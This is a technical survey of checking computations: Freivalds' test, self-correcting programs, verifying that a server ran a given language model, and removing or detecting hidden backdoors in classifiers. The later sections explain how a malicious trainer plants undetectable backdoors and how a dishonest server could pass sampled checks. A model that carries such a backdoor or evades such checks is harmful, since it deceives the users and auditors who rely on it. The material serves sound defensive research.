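$$A = \begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix},\quad B = \begin{pmatrix}5&6\\7&8\end{pmatrix},\quad C = \begin{pmatrix}19&22\\43&51\end{pmatrix}.$$

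The last entry of $C$ should be 50. With $r = (1,1)$, $Br$ is $(11, 15)$ and $A(Br)$ is $(41, 93)$, but $Cr$ is $(41, 94)$, so the user rejects $C$. With $r = (1,0)$, $A(Br)$ and $Cr$ are both $(19, 43)$, because $r$ multiplies the column with the error by zero. Two of the four vectors in which each entry is 0 or 1 expose the error.

No wrong product does better than this. Let $D = AB - C$, and suppose that its entry $d_{ij}$ isn't zero. The check accepts only if $Dr = 0$, which requires

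$$d_{i1}r_1 + d_{i2}r_2 + \dots + d_{in}r_n = 0.$$

Once the other entries of $r$ are fixed, only one value of $r_j$ makes this sum zero. If $r_j$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, the chance of drawing that value is at most 1/2. If the arithmetic is modulo a prime $p$ and $r_j$ is equally likely to be any remainder, the chance is at most $1/p$.

For $n = 10{,}000$, the standard way to compute $AB$ takes $n^3 = 10^{12}$ multiplications, and one round of the check takes $3 \times 10^8$. With 0/1 vectors, twenty rounds take $6 \times 10^9$ multiplications and reduce the soundness error to below one in a million. With arithmetic modulo a prime near two billion, a single round has a soundness error of about one in two billion.

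The user must draw $r$ after receiving $C$. A program with access to $r$ in advance could change two entries in a row of $C$ so that the changes cancel when the user multiplies $C$ by $r$.

The check takes about $n^2$ steps, so it meets Blum's little-oh requirement when compared with the best known method for multiplying matrices. The fastest published methods take about $n^{2.372}$ steps. *Hardness Self-Amplification in Linear Algebra and Fine-Grained Cryptography* (Couteau, Melissaris and Sajith, 2026) also cites a recent OpenAI result that lowers the exponent to 9/4 for complex numbers, and a later preprint that extends it to every field. The check would no longer meet the requirement if someone found a way to multiply matrices in time proportional to $n^2$.

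### Correcting a program that is usually wrong

Rejecting a wrong product doesn't give the user the right one. Random splitting, the method that corrects modular multiplication, also works for matrices. The corrector draws random matrices $X$ and $Y$ and uses

$$AB = (A+X)(B+Y) - (A+X)Y - X(B+Y) + XY,$$

calling the program for the four products. As before, a program with error rate $e$ spoils a trial with probability at most $4e$, so a majority vote needs $e$ to be below 1/8. Freivalds' check relaxes this to 1/4, because the user can test the result of each trial and needs only one to be right.

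Below that success rate, splitting can fail completely. Suppose the entries are modulo 2 and the program is right exactly when the top-left entry of the first matrix is 0, so it is right on half of all pairs. If the user's $A$ has a 1 in that position, exactly one of $A+X$ and $X$ also has a 1 there, so every trial includes two wrong products.

In 2022 Vahid Asadi, Alexander Golovnev, Tom Gur and Igor Shinkar found a way to correct programs with any success rate $a$ above zero. Asadi, Hirahara and Shimizu (2026), in *Improved Quantum Random Self-Reduction for Linear Problems*, explain the idea for a program that multiplies vectors by a fixed matrix. The inputs on which the program is right may have no pattern, but a theorem of additive combinatorics guarantees a large subspace in which every vector can be written in many ways by adding and subtracting a few of these good inputs. The corrector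 tries random decompositions until one consists entirely of good inputs. The theorem's lower bound on the chance that a decomposition does so falls faster than any fixed power of $a$, so the bound on the number of tries is large when $a$ is small. The corrector also produces a long list of candidate answers, most of them wrong, and needs a way to recognize the right one.

Shuichi Hirahara and Nobutaka Shimizu later reduced the number of calls to $1/a$ times some logarithmic factors. In November 2026, Couteau, Melissaris and Sajith removed those factors. Their algorithm first works on a uniformly random pair $(A_0, B_0)$ and repeats these steps:

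1. Draw four random vectors $u$, $v$, $u'$ and $v'$. Replace $A$ by $A + uv^{\top}$ and $B$ by $B + u'v'^{\top}$. Here $uv^{\top}$ is the matrix whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is $u_iv_j$.
2. Work out how much the product has changed. The change is
$$(Au')v'^{\top} + u(v^{\top}B) + (v^{\top}u')\,uv'^{\top},$$
where $A$ and $B$ are the matrices before the step. This takes only about $n^2$ operations. Add it to a running total $E$.
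3. Call the program on the new pair and subtract $E$ from its answer. If the program was right, the result is $A_0B_0$.
4. Apply Freivalds' check to the result and stop if it passes.

Drawing a completely new pair each time would also find one on which the program is right, but there would be no efficient way to recover $A_0B_0$ from that pair's product. The small random changes make efficient recovery possible, and they also lead away from bad inputs quickly. In the example with the top-left entry, each step changes that entry with probability 1/4, so the program is soon right.

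The general proof starts with rules of this simple kind. Take any weighted sum of the entries of $A$ and $B$ modulo a prime $q$. One step makes the sum uniformly random with probability at least $1 - 1/q$, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. Fourier analysis writes any other dependence of the program's success on its inputs as a combination of such sums. It follows that $t$ calls in a row all fail with probability at most

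$$(1-a)\left(1 - \left(1-\tfrac1q\right)a\right)^{t-1},$$

averaged over the starting pairs. If the program is right on only 1% of pairs and $q$ is large, 500 calls all fail with probability below 0.7%, practically the same as for 500 independent pairs.

Freivalds' check rejects nearly every wrong candidate on its first test. Without the check, the user would have about 99 wrong candidates for every right one, and a vote would be useless because the wrong ones might agree with each other.

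To multiply two particular matrices, the user applies this procedure to each of the four random pairs in the splitting identity. For $a = 1\%$ and large $q$, this takes about 400 calls on average. If the program adapts its answers to earlier calls, the search could fail, but the user still wouldn't accept a wrong product, because the user draws each test vector only after receiving the answer.

Couteau and colleagues also handle programs that never return a fully correct product. Every candidate then fails Freivalds' check, so the user has to recover the product entry by entry. Before each call, the user randomly reorders and rescales the rows of $A$ and the columns of $B$, then undoes these changes in the answer. This prevents the program from making errors in the same places every time or repeating the same wrong value in one place, so the right value becomes the most common one for every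 entry across calls. The method works as long as the program gets more than $1/q$ of the entries right, which is the share it would get by guessing.

For systems of linear equations $Mx = y$, the same kind of walk corrects a solver for almost every matrix $M$, but not all. Splitting can reach every input in matrix multiplication because the entries of the product are low-degree polynomials in the entries of the matrices, but the solutions of linear systems lack this structure.

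### Why the check saves nothing on a single vector

A language model writes its reply one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, it multiplies a vector by a long series of weight matrices, with steps that need less computation in between. The model Qwen3-32B uses 257 such products per token. Its weights are public, as are those of many strong models, but few people own the hardware for the largest ones. *Maverick* (Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate of $0.55 million to $1 million for the machines needed to run Kimi K3. Most users therefore rent a server. Its owner can save money by running a smaller model instead, and users may not be able to tell from the replies.

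To check each claim $Mx = y$, the user can draw a random $r$ and compare $(r^{\top}M)x$ with $r^{\top}y$. Computing $r^{\top}M$ takes as many multiplications as computing $Mx$, which is $10^8$ for a square matrix with 10,000 rows, so Freivalds' check is efficient only when the user can use one $r^{\top}M$ for many vectors. This is possible for the prompt, because the server can process all its tokens together, but the server then generates the reply one vector at a time.

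An earlier system called Slalom computes $r^{\top}M$ once, keeps it secret and reuses it, so each check takes very little computation. But according to Merbaum and colleagues, this secret leaks over a bounded number of queries, and a server that learned $r$ could return wrong results that pass the check. Replacing $r$ requires another pass over all the model's weights.

### Maverick: sparse challenges and a code

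Merbaum and colleagues reduce the computation needed for each new challenge. They begin with a *sparse* challenge, a vector $e$ that is zero except in $t$ random places, so computing $e^{\top}M$ involves only $t$ rows of $M$. A sparse challenge alone is a poor check, because a wrong $y$ may differ from $Mx$ in only one entry. With 10,000 entries and $t = 31$, the challenge would be nonzero at that entry only 0.3% of the time.

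An error-correcting code solves this problem. It turns a list of $m$ numbers into a longer list, so that the encodings of any two different lists differ in many places. Maverick's main test of the check uses a code that makes lists eight times as long, and the encodings of two different lists should differ in at least half of their places. If $y$ is wrong in one entry out of 10,000, the encodings of $y$ and $Mx$ differ in at least 40,000 of their 80,000 places. The chance that 31 randomly chosen places include none of these differences is below $2^{-31}$.

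Write the encoding of $y$ as $G^{\top}y$. The user can't afford to compute $Mx$ and encode it, but its encoding is also $(G^{\top}M)x$, and $Q = G^{\top}M$ depends only on the model. Someone can compute $Q$ once for all users, and anyone can confirm it, since the weights and the code are public. A check then has four steps:

1. Encode the server's answer $y$.
2. Pick $t$ random places in the encoding, give each a random nonzero weight, and add up the weighted entries.
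3. Combine the same $t$ rows of $Q$ with the same weights, and multiply the result by $x$.
4. Accept if the two numbers are equal.

Let $\delta$ be the smallest fraction of places in which two encodings can differ. Modulo a prime $p$, a wrong answer passes with probability at most

$$(1-\delta)^t + \frac{1}{p-1}.$$

The first term is the chance of missing every place where the encodings differ. The second is the chance that the weighted differences cancel, derived as in Freivalds' proof. With $\delta = 1/2$, $t = 31$ and a prime near two billion, the total is about one in a billion. Two independent checks reduce it to about one in $10^{18}$.

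For a matrix with 10,000 rows and columns, two checks take about 640,000 multiplications plus the encoding of $y$, compared with $10^8$ to compute the product. Merbaum and colleagues measured 4 milliseconds to check a product with 16,384 rows on one processor core and 135 milliseconds to compute it. At 1,024 rows, checking and computing took equally long, so the method saves time only for large matrices.

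To let the client check a whole reply, the server sends it the result of every matrix product from the model's run. The client starts from the prompt and carries out the other steps itself, which take less computation, so it knows what the input to each product should have been. It also confirms that every token the server chose has the highest score. For this to work, the client's laptop must get exactly the same results as the server's graphics processor. Maverick therefore builds these other steps only from addition, subtraction, multiplication, division and square roots, in a fixed order, because the floating-point standard specifies the exact result of each operation.

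The matrix products use integers modulo a prime. Maverick rounds the weights to 8 bits and scales each input so that no sum can exceed the modulus. It returns to floating point after every product so the integers don't grow from one layer to the next.

### Speed and accuracy

Merbaum and colleagues tested two weak clients, a laptop without a separate graphics card and a desktop with a 16 GB one:

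| Model | Client | Tokens per second with Maverick | Without a server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | Laptop | about 8 | close to an hour for 128 tokens |
| Qwen3-32B | Desktop | about 18 | about ten minutes for 128 tokens |
| Llama 4 (400 billion parameters) | Laptop | 7–15 | cannot run |
| Llama 4 (400 billion parameters) | Desktop | 24–33 | cannot run |

The 81- to 270-fold speedups on Qwen3-32B are so large because the model doesn't fit in either machine's memory. Without a server, each machine has to read part of the model from disk for every token. A user with enough memory would gain much less.

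Checking a token of Qwen3-32B takes the laptop only 8.5 milliseconds. The network is the main limit, since the server sends about 13.8 MB for each token, or nearly 14 GB for a reply of 1,000 tokens. The desktop halves the amount of data sent by computing some of the products itself.

In these tests the client prepared its challenges in advance and reused them for all requests. It could do the same with ordinary Freivalds vectors, so the speeds in the table don't depend on the code. The code helps when the client wants new challenges for every request. Maverick prepared them in about 1.5 seconds, while the ordinary method needed more than 7. This made Maverick 1.5 to 3 times faster on short requests, but the two were equally fast on longer ones. A client that makes new challenges also has to store $Q$, which takes 256 GB for Qwen3-32B, whereas one that reuses its challenges needs 1.65 GB in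 total.

Rounding the weights and inputs has little effect on accuracy as usually measured, by *perplexity*. Perplexity is lower when a model predicts a text better. It changed by at most 0.04% for Qwen3-32B and Qwen2.5-72B, and fell by 0.2% for Llama 4, a slight improvement.

Maverick can also hide the prompt by adding a random-looking mask to each input. The client builds the mask from a few columns of another precomputed matrix, so it can remove the mask's effect from the result with little computation. Every product then requires a separate exchange of messages, which is practical only over very fast connections, such as those inside a data centre.

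### Proofs that the server computes

Maverick works only if the weights are public. A company that wants to keep them secret can instead publish a *commitment*, a short string that fixes the weights without revealing them, and attach a proof to each reply.

Many of these proofs apply the sum-check protocol to one layer at a time. Shafi Goldwasser, Yael Kalai and Guy Rothblum introduced the method, known as GKR, in 2008. Liang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agree on the Model, Verify the Inference*, use it for a modified language model. Consider a layer that computes $y = Wx$. As in the proofs for PSPACE and EXP, the prover and verifier extend the lists of numbers $y$, $W$ and $x$ to polynomials $\tilde y$, $\tilde W$ and $\tilde x$. For any point $r$,

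$$\tilde y(r) = \sum_k \tilde W(r,k)\,\tilde x(k).$$

The sum-check protocol reduces a claim about this sum to one value of $\tilde W$ and one value of $\tilde x$, both at random points. For 8,192 inputs, this takes 13 rounds. The server proves the value of $\tilde W$ using the commitment. The value of $\tilde x$ is a claim about the output of the previous layer, so the two parties repeat the process for each earlier layer until they reach the input, which the verifier knows.

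This works well for matrix products, but language models also contain steps such as normalization that aren't polynomials. Liang and colleagues leave these steps outside the proof. Their verifier accepts certain correction factors without proof that they are the ones the model would produce. The protocol also delegates some calculations to a second machine and assumes that machine doesn't collude with the server.

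*DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) also covers these steps, using proofs that each value appears in the right table. It proves 174 tokens per minute for GPT-2 and 86 for Gemma 3, and verification takes 1 to 3.7 seconds. The proofs are *zero-knowledge*, meaning they reveal nothing secret beyond the truth of the claim.

Anthropic published a much faster prototype, FlashProve, on 2 November 2026. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), the prototype proves about 110 tokens per second for the 400-billion-parameter Llama 4 Maverick on a single H100 graphics processor. The proof for a 1,024-token request is about 19 MB, and an ordinary processor can check it in 17 to 21 seconds. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that an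 earlier system took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens of the same model.

The figure of 110 tokens per second includes the tokens of the prompt. Merbaum and colleagues cite a time of 58.8 seconds to prove a single new token after a prompt of 1,024 tokens, so FlashProve would be far slower than Maverick for a user who waited for each proof. Proving also takes 72 to 94 times as much graphics-processor time as running the model with ordinary software. Still, *AViD Workshop 2026*, a report published by FAR.AI, treats real-time proofs for frontier models as increasingly plausible in the coming years.

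FlashProve handles at most 1,024 tokens of context and only mixture-of-experts models, which use a fraction of their weights for each token. It also proves the computation of an integer version of the model that always picks the highest-scoring token, while most providers use floating-point arithmetic. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 stored replies from floating-point inference matched the integer model's first choice at every position. A provider would therefore have to serve the integer model rather than add such proofs to its existing service.

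### Proving only some of the layers

*Seal, Then Sample* (Lim and Yong, 2026) reduces the proving work by having the server prove only randomly chosen parts of the computation. The server divides the computation into chunks and commits to the numbers that pass from each chunk to the next. It receives the choice of chunks to prove only after it has made these commitments.

For Llama-2-70B, a server proved 5 of 163 chunks in 1,259 seconds, and the verifier needed 46.3 seconds. The five always include the first and last chunks, which connect the proof to the prompt and the reply. The other three are chosen at random, so a single false chunk among the remaining 161 escapes detection 98% of the time. If the server kept repeating the same false claim, it would take 37 independent audits to have a 50% chance of catching it, and 160 to have a 95% chance.

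Sparse challenges without a code have the same weakness. Maverick's code spreads one wrong number across half of a long list, so checking a few random places is enough to find it. Lim and Yong's protocol has no such code, so a false chunk affects only one place, and a few random checks can miss it.

The random choice must also come from outside the server. If it depended only on the server's commitments, a dishonest server could keep preparing false computations until the sample missed the false part. On GPT-2, each attempt took 12.5 milliseconds.

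### Asking several servers

A client who doesn't need a proof can give the same task to two or more servers. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) guarantees a correct result if at least one of them is honest. The client accepts the result if the servers agree. Otherwise a referee, who may be the client, settles the dispute. The referee uses the disagreement to decide where to look for the error, as the selector for two satisfiability programs does.

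Each server sends short fingerprints (hashes) of each operation's inputs and outputs. The referee finds the first operation where the servers had the same input but got different outputs, and repeats only that one. This takes about a hundredth of the resources needed to run the model. For disputes about training, which can involve many thousands of steps, the referee first finds the step at which the servers diverged. The servers rerun part of the training to supply more detailed fingerprints, but with 20 checkpoints at each level this adds less than 6% to their work.

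The method requires honest servers to always get identical results, but servers with different hardware often don't. Computers round after every floating-point addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. In double precision, $(10^{16} + 1) - 10^{16}$ gives 0, but $(10^{16} - 10^{16}) + 1$ gives 1. Arun and colleagues therefore wrote versions of the common operations that always add in the same order. On a Llama model with one billion parameters, these took about 60% longer than the ordinary versions. Two servers together therefore use a little over three times the computing time of one ordinary run of the model.

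That takes little computation compared with a proof, but the client will accept a wrong answer if the servers collude or run the same compromised software.

The four approaches place the cost and the trust in different places:

| Method | Extra computing by servers | Work for the client | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maverick | Almost none | Cheaper steps of the model, checks, heavy network traffic | The weights are public |
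| FlashProve | 72–94 times ordinary inference | 17–21 seconds per proof | Integer model, at most 1,024 tokens |
| Sampled proofs (Llama-2-70B) | 1,259 seconds for 5 of 163 chunks | 46.3 seconds per proof | The user tolerates a high chance of missing a false chunk |
| Verde | A second server, and about 60% more time on each | One operation if the servers disagree | At least one server is honest |

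### What an accepted reply means

When one of these methods accepts a reply and its conditions hold, the user knows that the named model produces this output for this input. Sampled proofs give much weaker evidence unless they cover every chunk. The methods check the model's computation, not whether its reply is true, so if the model answers that Sydney is the capital of Australia, a server that runs it faithfully will pass every check.

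A commitment fixes a set of numbers, whatever name the provider gives them, so somebody other than the provider has to confirm that they belong to the model the user wanted. The numbers may also be a rounded version that behaves differently from the original. In Lim and Yong's tests, the integer and floating-point versions of a small model, TinyLlama, ranked the same token first at about 85% of positions. An earlier integer version rounded some values too coarsely and produced nonsense, but a proof that the server had run it correctly would have been just as valid.

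These checks are therefore most useful when someone has already examined the model. As Help Net Security points out, an outside evaluator currently can't confirm that the model they tested is the one a company serves to the public. With a commitment and proofs, users could confirm that they are getting the model the evaluator tested, though it would still have any faults the evaluator missed.

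## Classifiers that may contain hidden backdoors

Proof that a provider ran a particular model doesn't help much if the model's maker built a fault into it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a tax authority that buys a model to screen returns. A human auditor examines every return the model flags as possible fraud, and the authority accepts the rest. The company that trained the model can show that it classifies 90% of random returns correctly. But the company has also hidden a *backdoor* in the model, which makes it give wrong answers of the company's choosing on inputs the company knows. The model might clear everyone on a secret list. Or it might clear any return with a certain small change, such as a particular abbreviation in the street address, and the company could sell the right change to tax evaders.

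### Why accuracy is no evidence against a backdoor

Suppose the secret list has 1,000 names out of 150 million taxpayers. A test on 10,000 random returns has about a 6% chance of including anyone on the list. Even if it did, the wrong answer would look like one of the roughly 1,000 ordinary mistakes that a 90% accurate model makes on such a test. Returns with the special change to the address are rarer still, because hardly any exist until the company sells them.

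In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a malicious trainer can give any classifier a backdoor that no efficient test with black-box access can detect. For some kinds of model, even a tester who can read all the weights and training data can't detect it. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes backdoors that even tests with unlimited computing power can't detect.

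These results also limit what a user can learn about *robustness*, a classifier's resistance to small malicious changes in its input. If someone can plant an undetectable backdoor in the output of a training method that normally produces robust classifiers, no efficient test can confirm that a given classifier is robust, because any test that passed the classifiers without a backdoor would also pass the ones with it.

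The user could instead demand a proof of honest training. Such a proof has to cover the random numbers used in training, and it requires a fixed training method, which is awkward if the user hired the company for its expertise. Alam and Saalmann (2026) point out in *Lecture 17*, their notes on an MIT lecture by Neekon Vafa, that the proof also can't rule out false training data.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

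Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues propose removing backdoors from a classifier without first checking whether it has any. They adapt self-correction, which computes the answer for one input from the program's answers on random inputs.

A self-corrector aims for the one right answer, $f(x)$. In machine learning there may not be one, since two returns can look identical when only one of them is fraudulent. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues therefore set a different goal for a *mitigator*, a program that can query the supplied model and may also use labelled examples from a trusted source. A mitigator is secure if its predictions are essentially the same whatever model the maker supplied, as long as that model's average error was low enough. More precisely, for each population of inputs and labels there must be a set of clean predictions, fixed without reference to the supplied model, that the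 mitigator reproduces with high probability. The mitigator must also be accurate on average and use fewer resources than training a new model.

Under this definition, the clean predictions may still be wrong about some taxpayers, but the company can't choose which ones. The definition covers every model with a low enough average error, whatever kind of backdoor the company planted.

The user can estimate that average error from a sample of labelled data, so they don't have to take it on trust. They do have to assume that the true labels follow some known kind of pattern.

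### Nearly linear labels

The simplest method is *local*, meaning it cleans one prediction at a time. It assumes that the inputs are uniformly distributed over a convex region in $n$ dimensions and that the true labels are close to a linear function $h$, possibly with a constant term. The user wants a prediction for $x^*$, which may be an input the maker has targeted.

The corrector for modular arithmetic would query the model at $x^* + r$ and $r$ for a random $r$. As with floating-point numbers, $x^* + r$ isn't distributed like ordinary data and may lie outside the region. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues use points on a line instead:

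1. Draw a random point $x$ from the region, and draw the line from $x^*$ through $x$ to the region's edge.
2. Pick a second point $x'$ on this line so that $x'$, taken alone, is also uniformly distributed over the region.
3. Query the model $f$ at both points. If their distances from $x^*$ are $r$ and $r'$, extend the straight line through the two answers back to distance 0, which gives
$$\frac{r f(x') - r' f(x)}{r - r'}.$$
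4. Repeat this on many lines. Discard every pair for which $r/|r-r'|$ exceeds $4n$, and take the median of the remaining results.

In step 2, the method draws the distance $r$ from $x^*$ to $x'$ with a probability density proportional to $r^{n-1}$, because the volume within distance $r$ grows as $r^n$. A uniform choice along the line would put $x'$ too close to $x^*$ too often. In a 100-dimensional ball centred on $x^*$, for example, it would land in the inner half of the radius half of the time, although that region contains only $2^{-100}$ of the volume.

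For example, let the region be a disc of radius 1, let the true label of the point $(u,v)$ be $1 + 2u + 3v$, and let $x^* = (0.1, 0.2)$, whose label is 1.8. The supplied model is right everywhere except within 0.1 of $x^*$, where it returns 0. This affects 1% of the disc. Say the two points are $(0.4, 0.6)$, at distance 0.5, and $(0.25, 0.4)$, at distance 0.25. The model returns 3.6 and 2.7, and the formula gives

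$$\frac{0.5 \times 2.7 - 0.25 \times 3.6}{0.25} = 1.8.$$

Each point has a 1% chance of landing in the corrupted area. If the second point had been at distance 0.08, the model would have returned 0 there and the result would have been about −0.69. Few pairs go wrong this way, so they hardly affect the median.

Small errors are a bigger problem because the formula can amplify them. With distances of 0.75 and 0.70, it multiplies the two answers by 14 and 15 before subtracting, so errors of 0.01 in opposite directions would shift the result by 0.29. The method discards this pair because 15 is above the limit of $4n = 8$. In high dimensions most pairs are like this one, since nearly all points lie almost as far from $x^*$ as the line allows. With $n = 100$, half of the second points fall in the last 0.7% of the line. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove that at least one pair in eight is still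 within the $4n$ limit.

The guarantee requires the labels to be within $\delta/20n$ of $h$ and the model's answers to be within $\delta/20n$ of the labels, with at most 1% exceptions in each case. When the method keeps a pair of answers, both are then within $\delta/10n$ of $h$ with probability at least 2/3. The two multipliers add up to at most $9n$, so such a pair gives a result within $0.9\delta$ of $h(x^*)$. With $320s$ lines, the median falls outside this range with probability at most $4e^{-s}$, for every $x^*$. Setting $s = 16$ brings the failure probability below one in a million and requires 5,120 lines and at most 10,240 queries, however large $n$ is. Fitting a linear function from scratch requires a number of labelled examples proportional to $n$, while this method needs only those used to check the model's accuracy.

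However, the precision it requires is hard to achieve. For 1,000 dimensions and a final error of 0.1, the labels must be within 0.000005 of a linear function on 99% of inputs, and few real quantities are that close to linear. The maker can also move the prediction anywhere within the permitted error. If the tax authority audited every return that scored above some threshold, the company could decide which returns near the threshold were audited.

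A second version reduces this influence if the noise in the labels is random, symmetric and unrelated to the inputs. It uses trusted examples to estimate the bias the maker introduced, then subtracts that bias. The average prediction is then exactly $h(x^*)$, although the maker can still affect how widely predictions scatter around it. When $n is large, with about $\sqrt n \ln n$ examples, the error grows from $\delta/n$ to only $\delta/n^{1/10}$. This guarantee is useful only for very large problems, because for $s$ examples the proof bounds the failure probability by $4e^{-(\ln s)^2/1152}$, which is below 1 only if $s$ exceeds about $10^{17}$.

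### Polynomials and functions with a few large coefficients

If the labels are close to a polynomial of degree $d$, the mitigator queries $d+1$ points on each line and interpolates, as Lipton's corrector does for the permanent. It makes $s(d+1)$ queries for $s$ lines, and it works even if the model is badly wrong on a fraction $1/20d$ of inputs. The number of examples needed to learn such a polynomial from scratch grows as $n$ to a power proportional to $d$.

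Again, small errors grow. To get predictions within $\delta_1$, the labels and the model must be accurate to within

$$\delta_0 = \frac{\delta_1}{4(80nd^2)^d}$$

on all the other inputs. For a quadratic in 10 variables, the denominator is about 41 million, so a final error of 0.1 requires an accuracy of about 2.4 billionths. Interpolation modulo a prime avoids this because its values are either exactly right or wrong. With real numbers, some growth of this kind is unavoidable, at least in a closely related problem for which Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove a lower bound.

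They also give a *global* method, which produces a whole clean model. Its inputs are lists of $n$ values, each 1 or −1. Every function of such inputs is a weighted sum of products of the inputs. The majority vote of three inputs, for example, is

$$\tfrac12 x_1 + \tfrac12 x_2 + \tfrac12 x_3 - \tfrac12 x_1x_2x_3.$$

The weights are the function's *Fourier coefficients*. The method assumes that the inputs are uniformly random and that the labels are close to a function whose nonzero coefficients all have size at least $\tau$, which is 1/2 for the majority vote. It has two steps:

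1. Query the supplied model to find the products with large coefficients. The Goldreich–Levin algorithm does this without going through all $2^n$ products.
2. Discard the model, and estimate the coefficients of these products from trusted labelled examples.

Suppose the supplied model and the function the labels follow each have a mean squared error of at most $(\tau/6)^2$. Then each coefficient of the model is within $\tau/3$ of the corresponding coefficient of that function. The products that belong in the function therefore have coefficients of at least $2\tau/3$ in the model, and all others have at most $\tau/3$. So every model that is accurate enough leads to the same list, except with negligible probability. The method takes only this list from the model, so the maker has practically no influence over the result.

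The number of queries is polynomial in $n$, $1/\tau$ and the security parameter $s$. If $\varepsilon_0$ is the mean squared error allowed for the supplied model and $\varepsilon_1$ the slightly larger one allowed for the clean model, the number of examples is proportional to

$$\frac{s + \log(1/\tau)}{\tau^2(\varepsilon_1 - \varepsilon_0)}.$$

The method saves the most time on rules that depend on only $\log_2 n$ of the $n$ inputs. Mitigation takes polynomial time for these rules, while theorists conjecture that learning them from random examples takes longer. But their coefficients can be as small as $2/n$. For yes-or-no labels the permitted error rate is $(\tau/12)^2$, so with $n = 1{,}000$ and $\tau = 2/n$, the supplied model may be wrong on only one case in 36 million. By the $3/N$ rule, confirming that would take over 100 million labelled examples. A tax model that is wrong 10% of the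 time wouldn't qualify for any of these methods.

### Why queries near the input aren't enough

*Randomized smoothing* is an older defence that also combines a model's answers at random points. It adds random noise to $x^*$ many times, queries the model on each noisy copy and returns the most common label. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each coordinate. If the most common label has probability $p$, a theorem of Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter guarantees that the smoothed model gives the same label everywhere within distance

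$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

of $x^*$, where a standard normal variable is below $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ with probability $p$. For $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p = 0.9$, $R$ is 0.64.

People can use smoothing on images because it requires only that nearby inputs mostly have the same label, not that the function satisfy an algebraic identity. It can remove a backdoor that responds to small changes to the input if the model is right on most inputs around the altered one.

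But the maker can corrupt the whole neighbourhood of a chosen input. In the disc example, the model returns 0 everywhere within 0.1 of $x^*$. With $\sigma = 0.02$, almost every noisy copy stays inside that area, so the mean or median of the answers is still 0. The line method gets the right answer from the same model because it spreads its queries over the whole disc.

More noise would reach beyond the corrupted area, but the maker could enlarge that area. In two dimensions, enlarging it soon lowers the model's accuracy noticeably. In 100 dimensions, even a ball with half the radius of the data region takes up almost none of its volume, so the maker can corrupt a very large neighbourhood without measurable loss of accuracy. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues analysed smoothing as a defence against backdoors and warn that it depends on knowing how large the maker's changes to the input can be.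 The noise needed to overcome a large enough change could make the classifier useless on honest inputs.

Researchers have recently tried to make repairs like smoothing more reliable. *Geometrically Constrained Learning I* (Lange, Marcussen and Vasilyan, 2026) introduces a model called *testable sanitization*. An algorithm is given a classifier that supposedly has few inputs near its decision boundary, the surface where its answer changes. The algorithm must either reject the classifier or return a similar one that does have few inputs near its boundary. This works for any distribution of inputs, but it reduces the distance over which the classifier is robust by a factor of $\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the number of input dimensions. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, that factor is almost 400.

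Lange and colleagues' algorithm trains a robust classifier from scratch. For normally distributed inputs, the classifier's error rate is at most $\varepsilon$ above that of the best robust classifier. The algorithm takes about $d^{K^2/\varepsilon^4}$ time, where $K$ measures how many inputs lie near the boundary, so it is practical only for small problems.

### What the true labels have to be like

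If the true labels don't follow the assumed pattern, a mitigator's guarantee no longer holds. No mitigator can work for every population and still take much less work than retraining. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues derive this from a 2009 theorem by Vitaly Feldman. Suppose a learning algorithm works for every distribution of inputs and can query the labels of inputs it chooses. Someone who can't make such queries could collect a moderate number of random labelled examples, treat them as the whole population, and run the algorithm on them, because they would already have the answer to every query. Being able to choose inputs therefore saves very little work. A mitigator whose model labels every input correctly is in the same position as that algorithm, because querying the model returns true labels.

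The argument doesn't apply when the inputs are uniformly distributed, because a small collection of examples does not resemble a uniform distribution. The labels must still have structure. If each label were set by a separate coin toss, the model's answers at other points would provide no information about the label of $x^*$.

Nobody knows of an identity of the required kind for images or language. For photographs, it would have to relate the correct label of one to the labels of several others, each of which looks like a random photograph on its own. Adding two photographs doesn't give a third with a predictable label. Alam and Saalmann list as an open question whether natural language is randomly self-reducible in any meaningful way. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues call their work preliminary evidence that such techniques could help with real models, and report no experiments.

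### Recognizing a trigger when it arrives

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, let the defender examine the model's code and ask only whether a particular input activates a backdoor. They define this as a game for a class of functions $F$:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function $f$ from $F$.
2. Chance draws a trigger $x^*$ from that distribution.
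3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function $f^*$ from $F$. It must give a different answer from $f$ at $x^*$, but may differ from $f$ on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs.
4. The defender receives either $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with the trigger, and has to tell which.

If the defender can win with high probability, the class is *defendable*. The order of the first two steps is essential. For example, in the class of functions that are 1 at a single input and 0 everywhere else, an attacker who knew the trigger before choosing the original function could choose the one that is 1 at the trigger, then move the 1 to a random input in the backdoored version. Whether given the original or the backdoored function, the defender would see a function that returns 0 on the given input and 1 at some unrelated input, and could only guess which one it had.

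A defender with unlimited computing power can label about $1/(5\varepsilon)$ random inputs with the suspect function and use them to predict the answer on the given input. With probability at least 4/5, this sample contains no inputs whose answers the attacker changed, so the prediction reflects the original function. The defender repeats this many times and rejects the input if most predictions disagree with the suspect function's answer.

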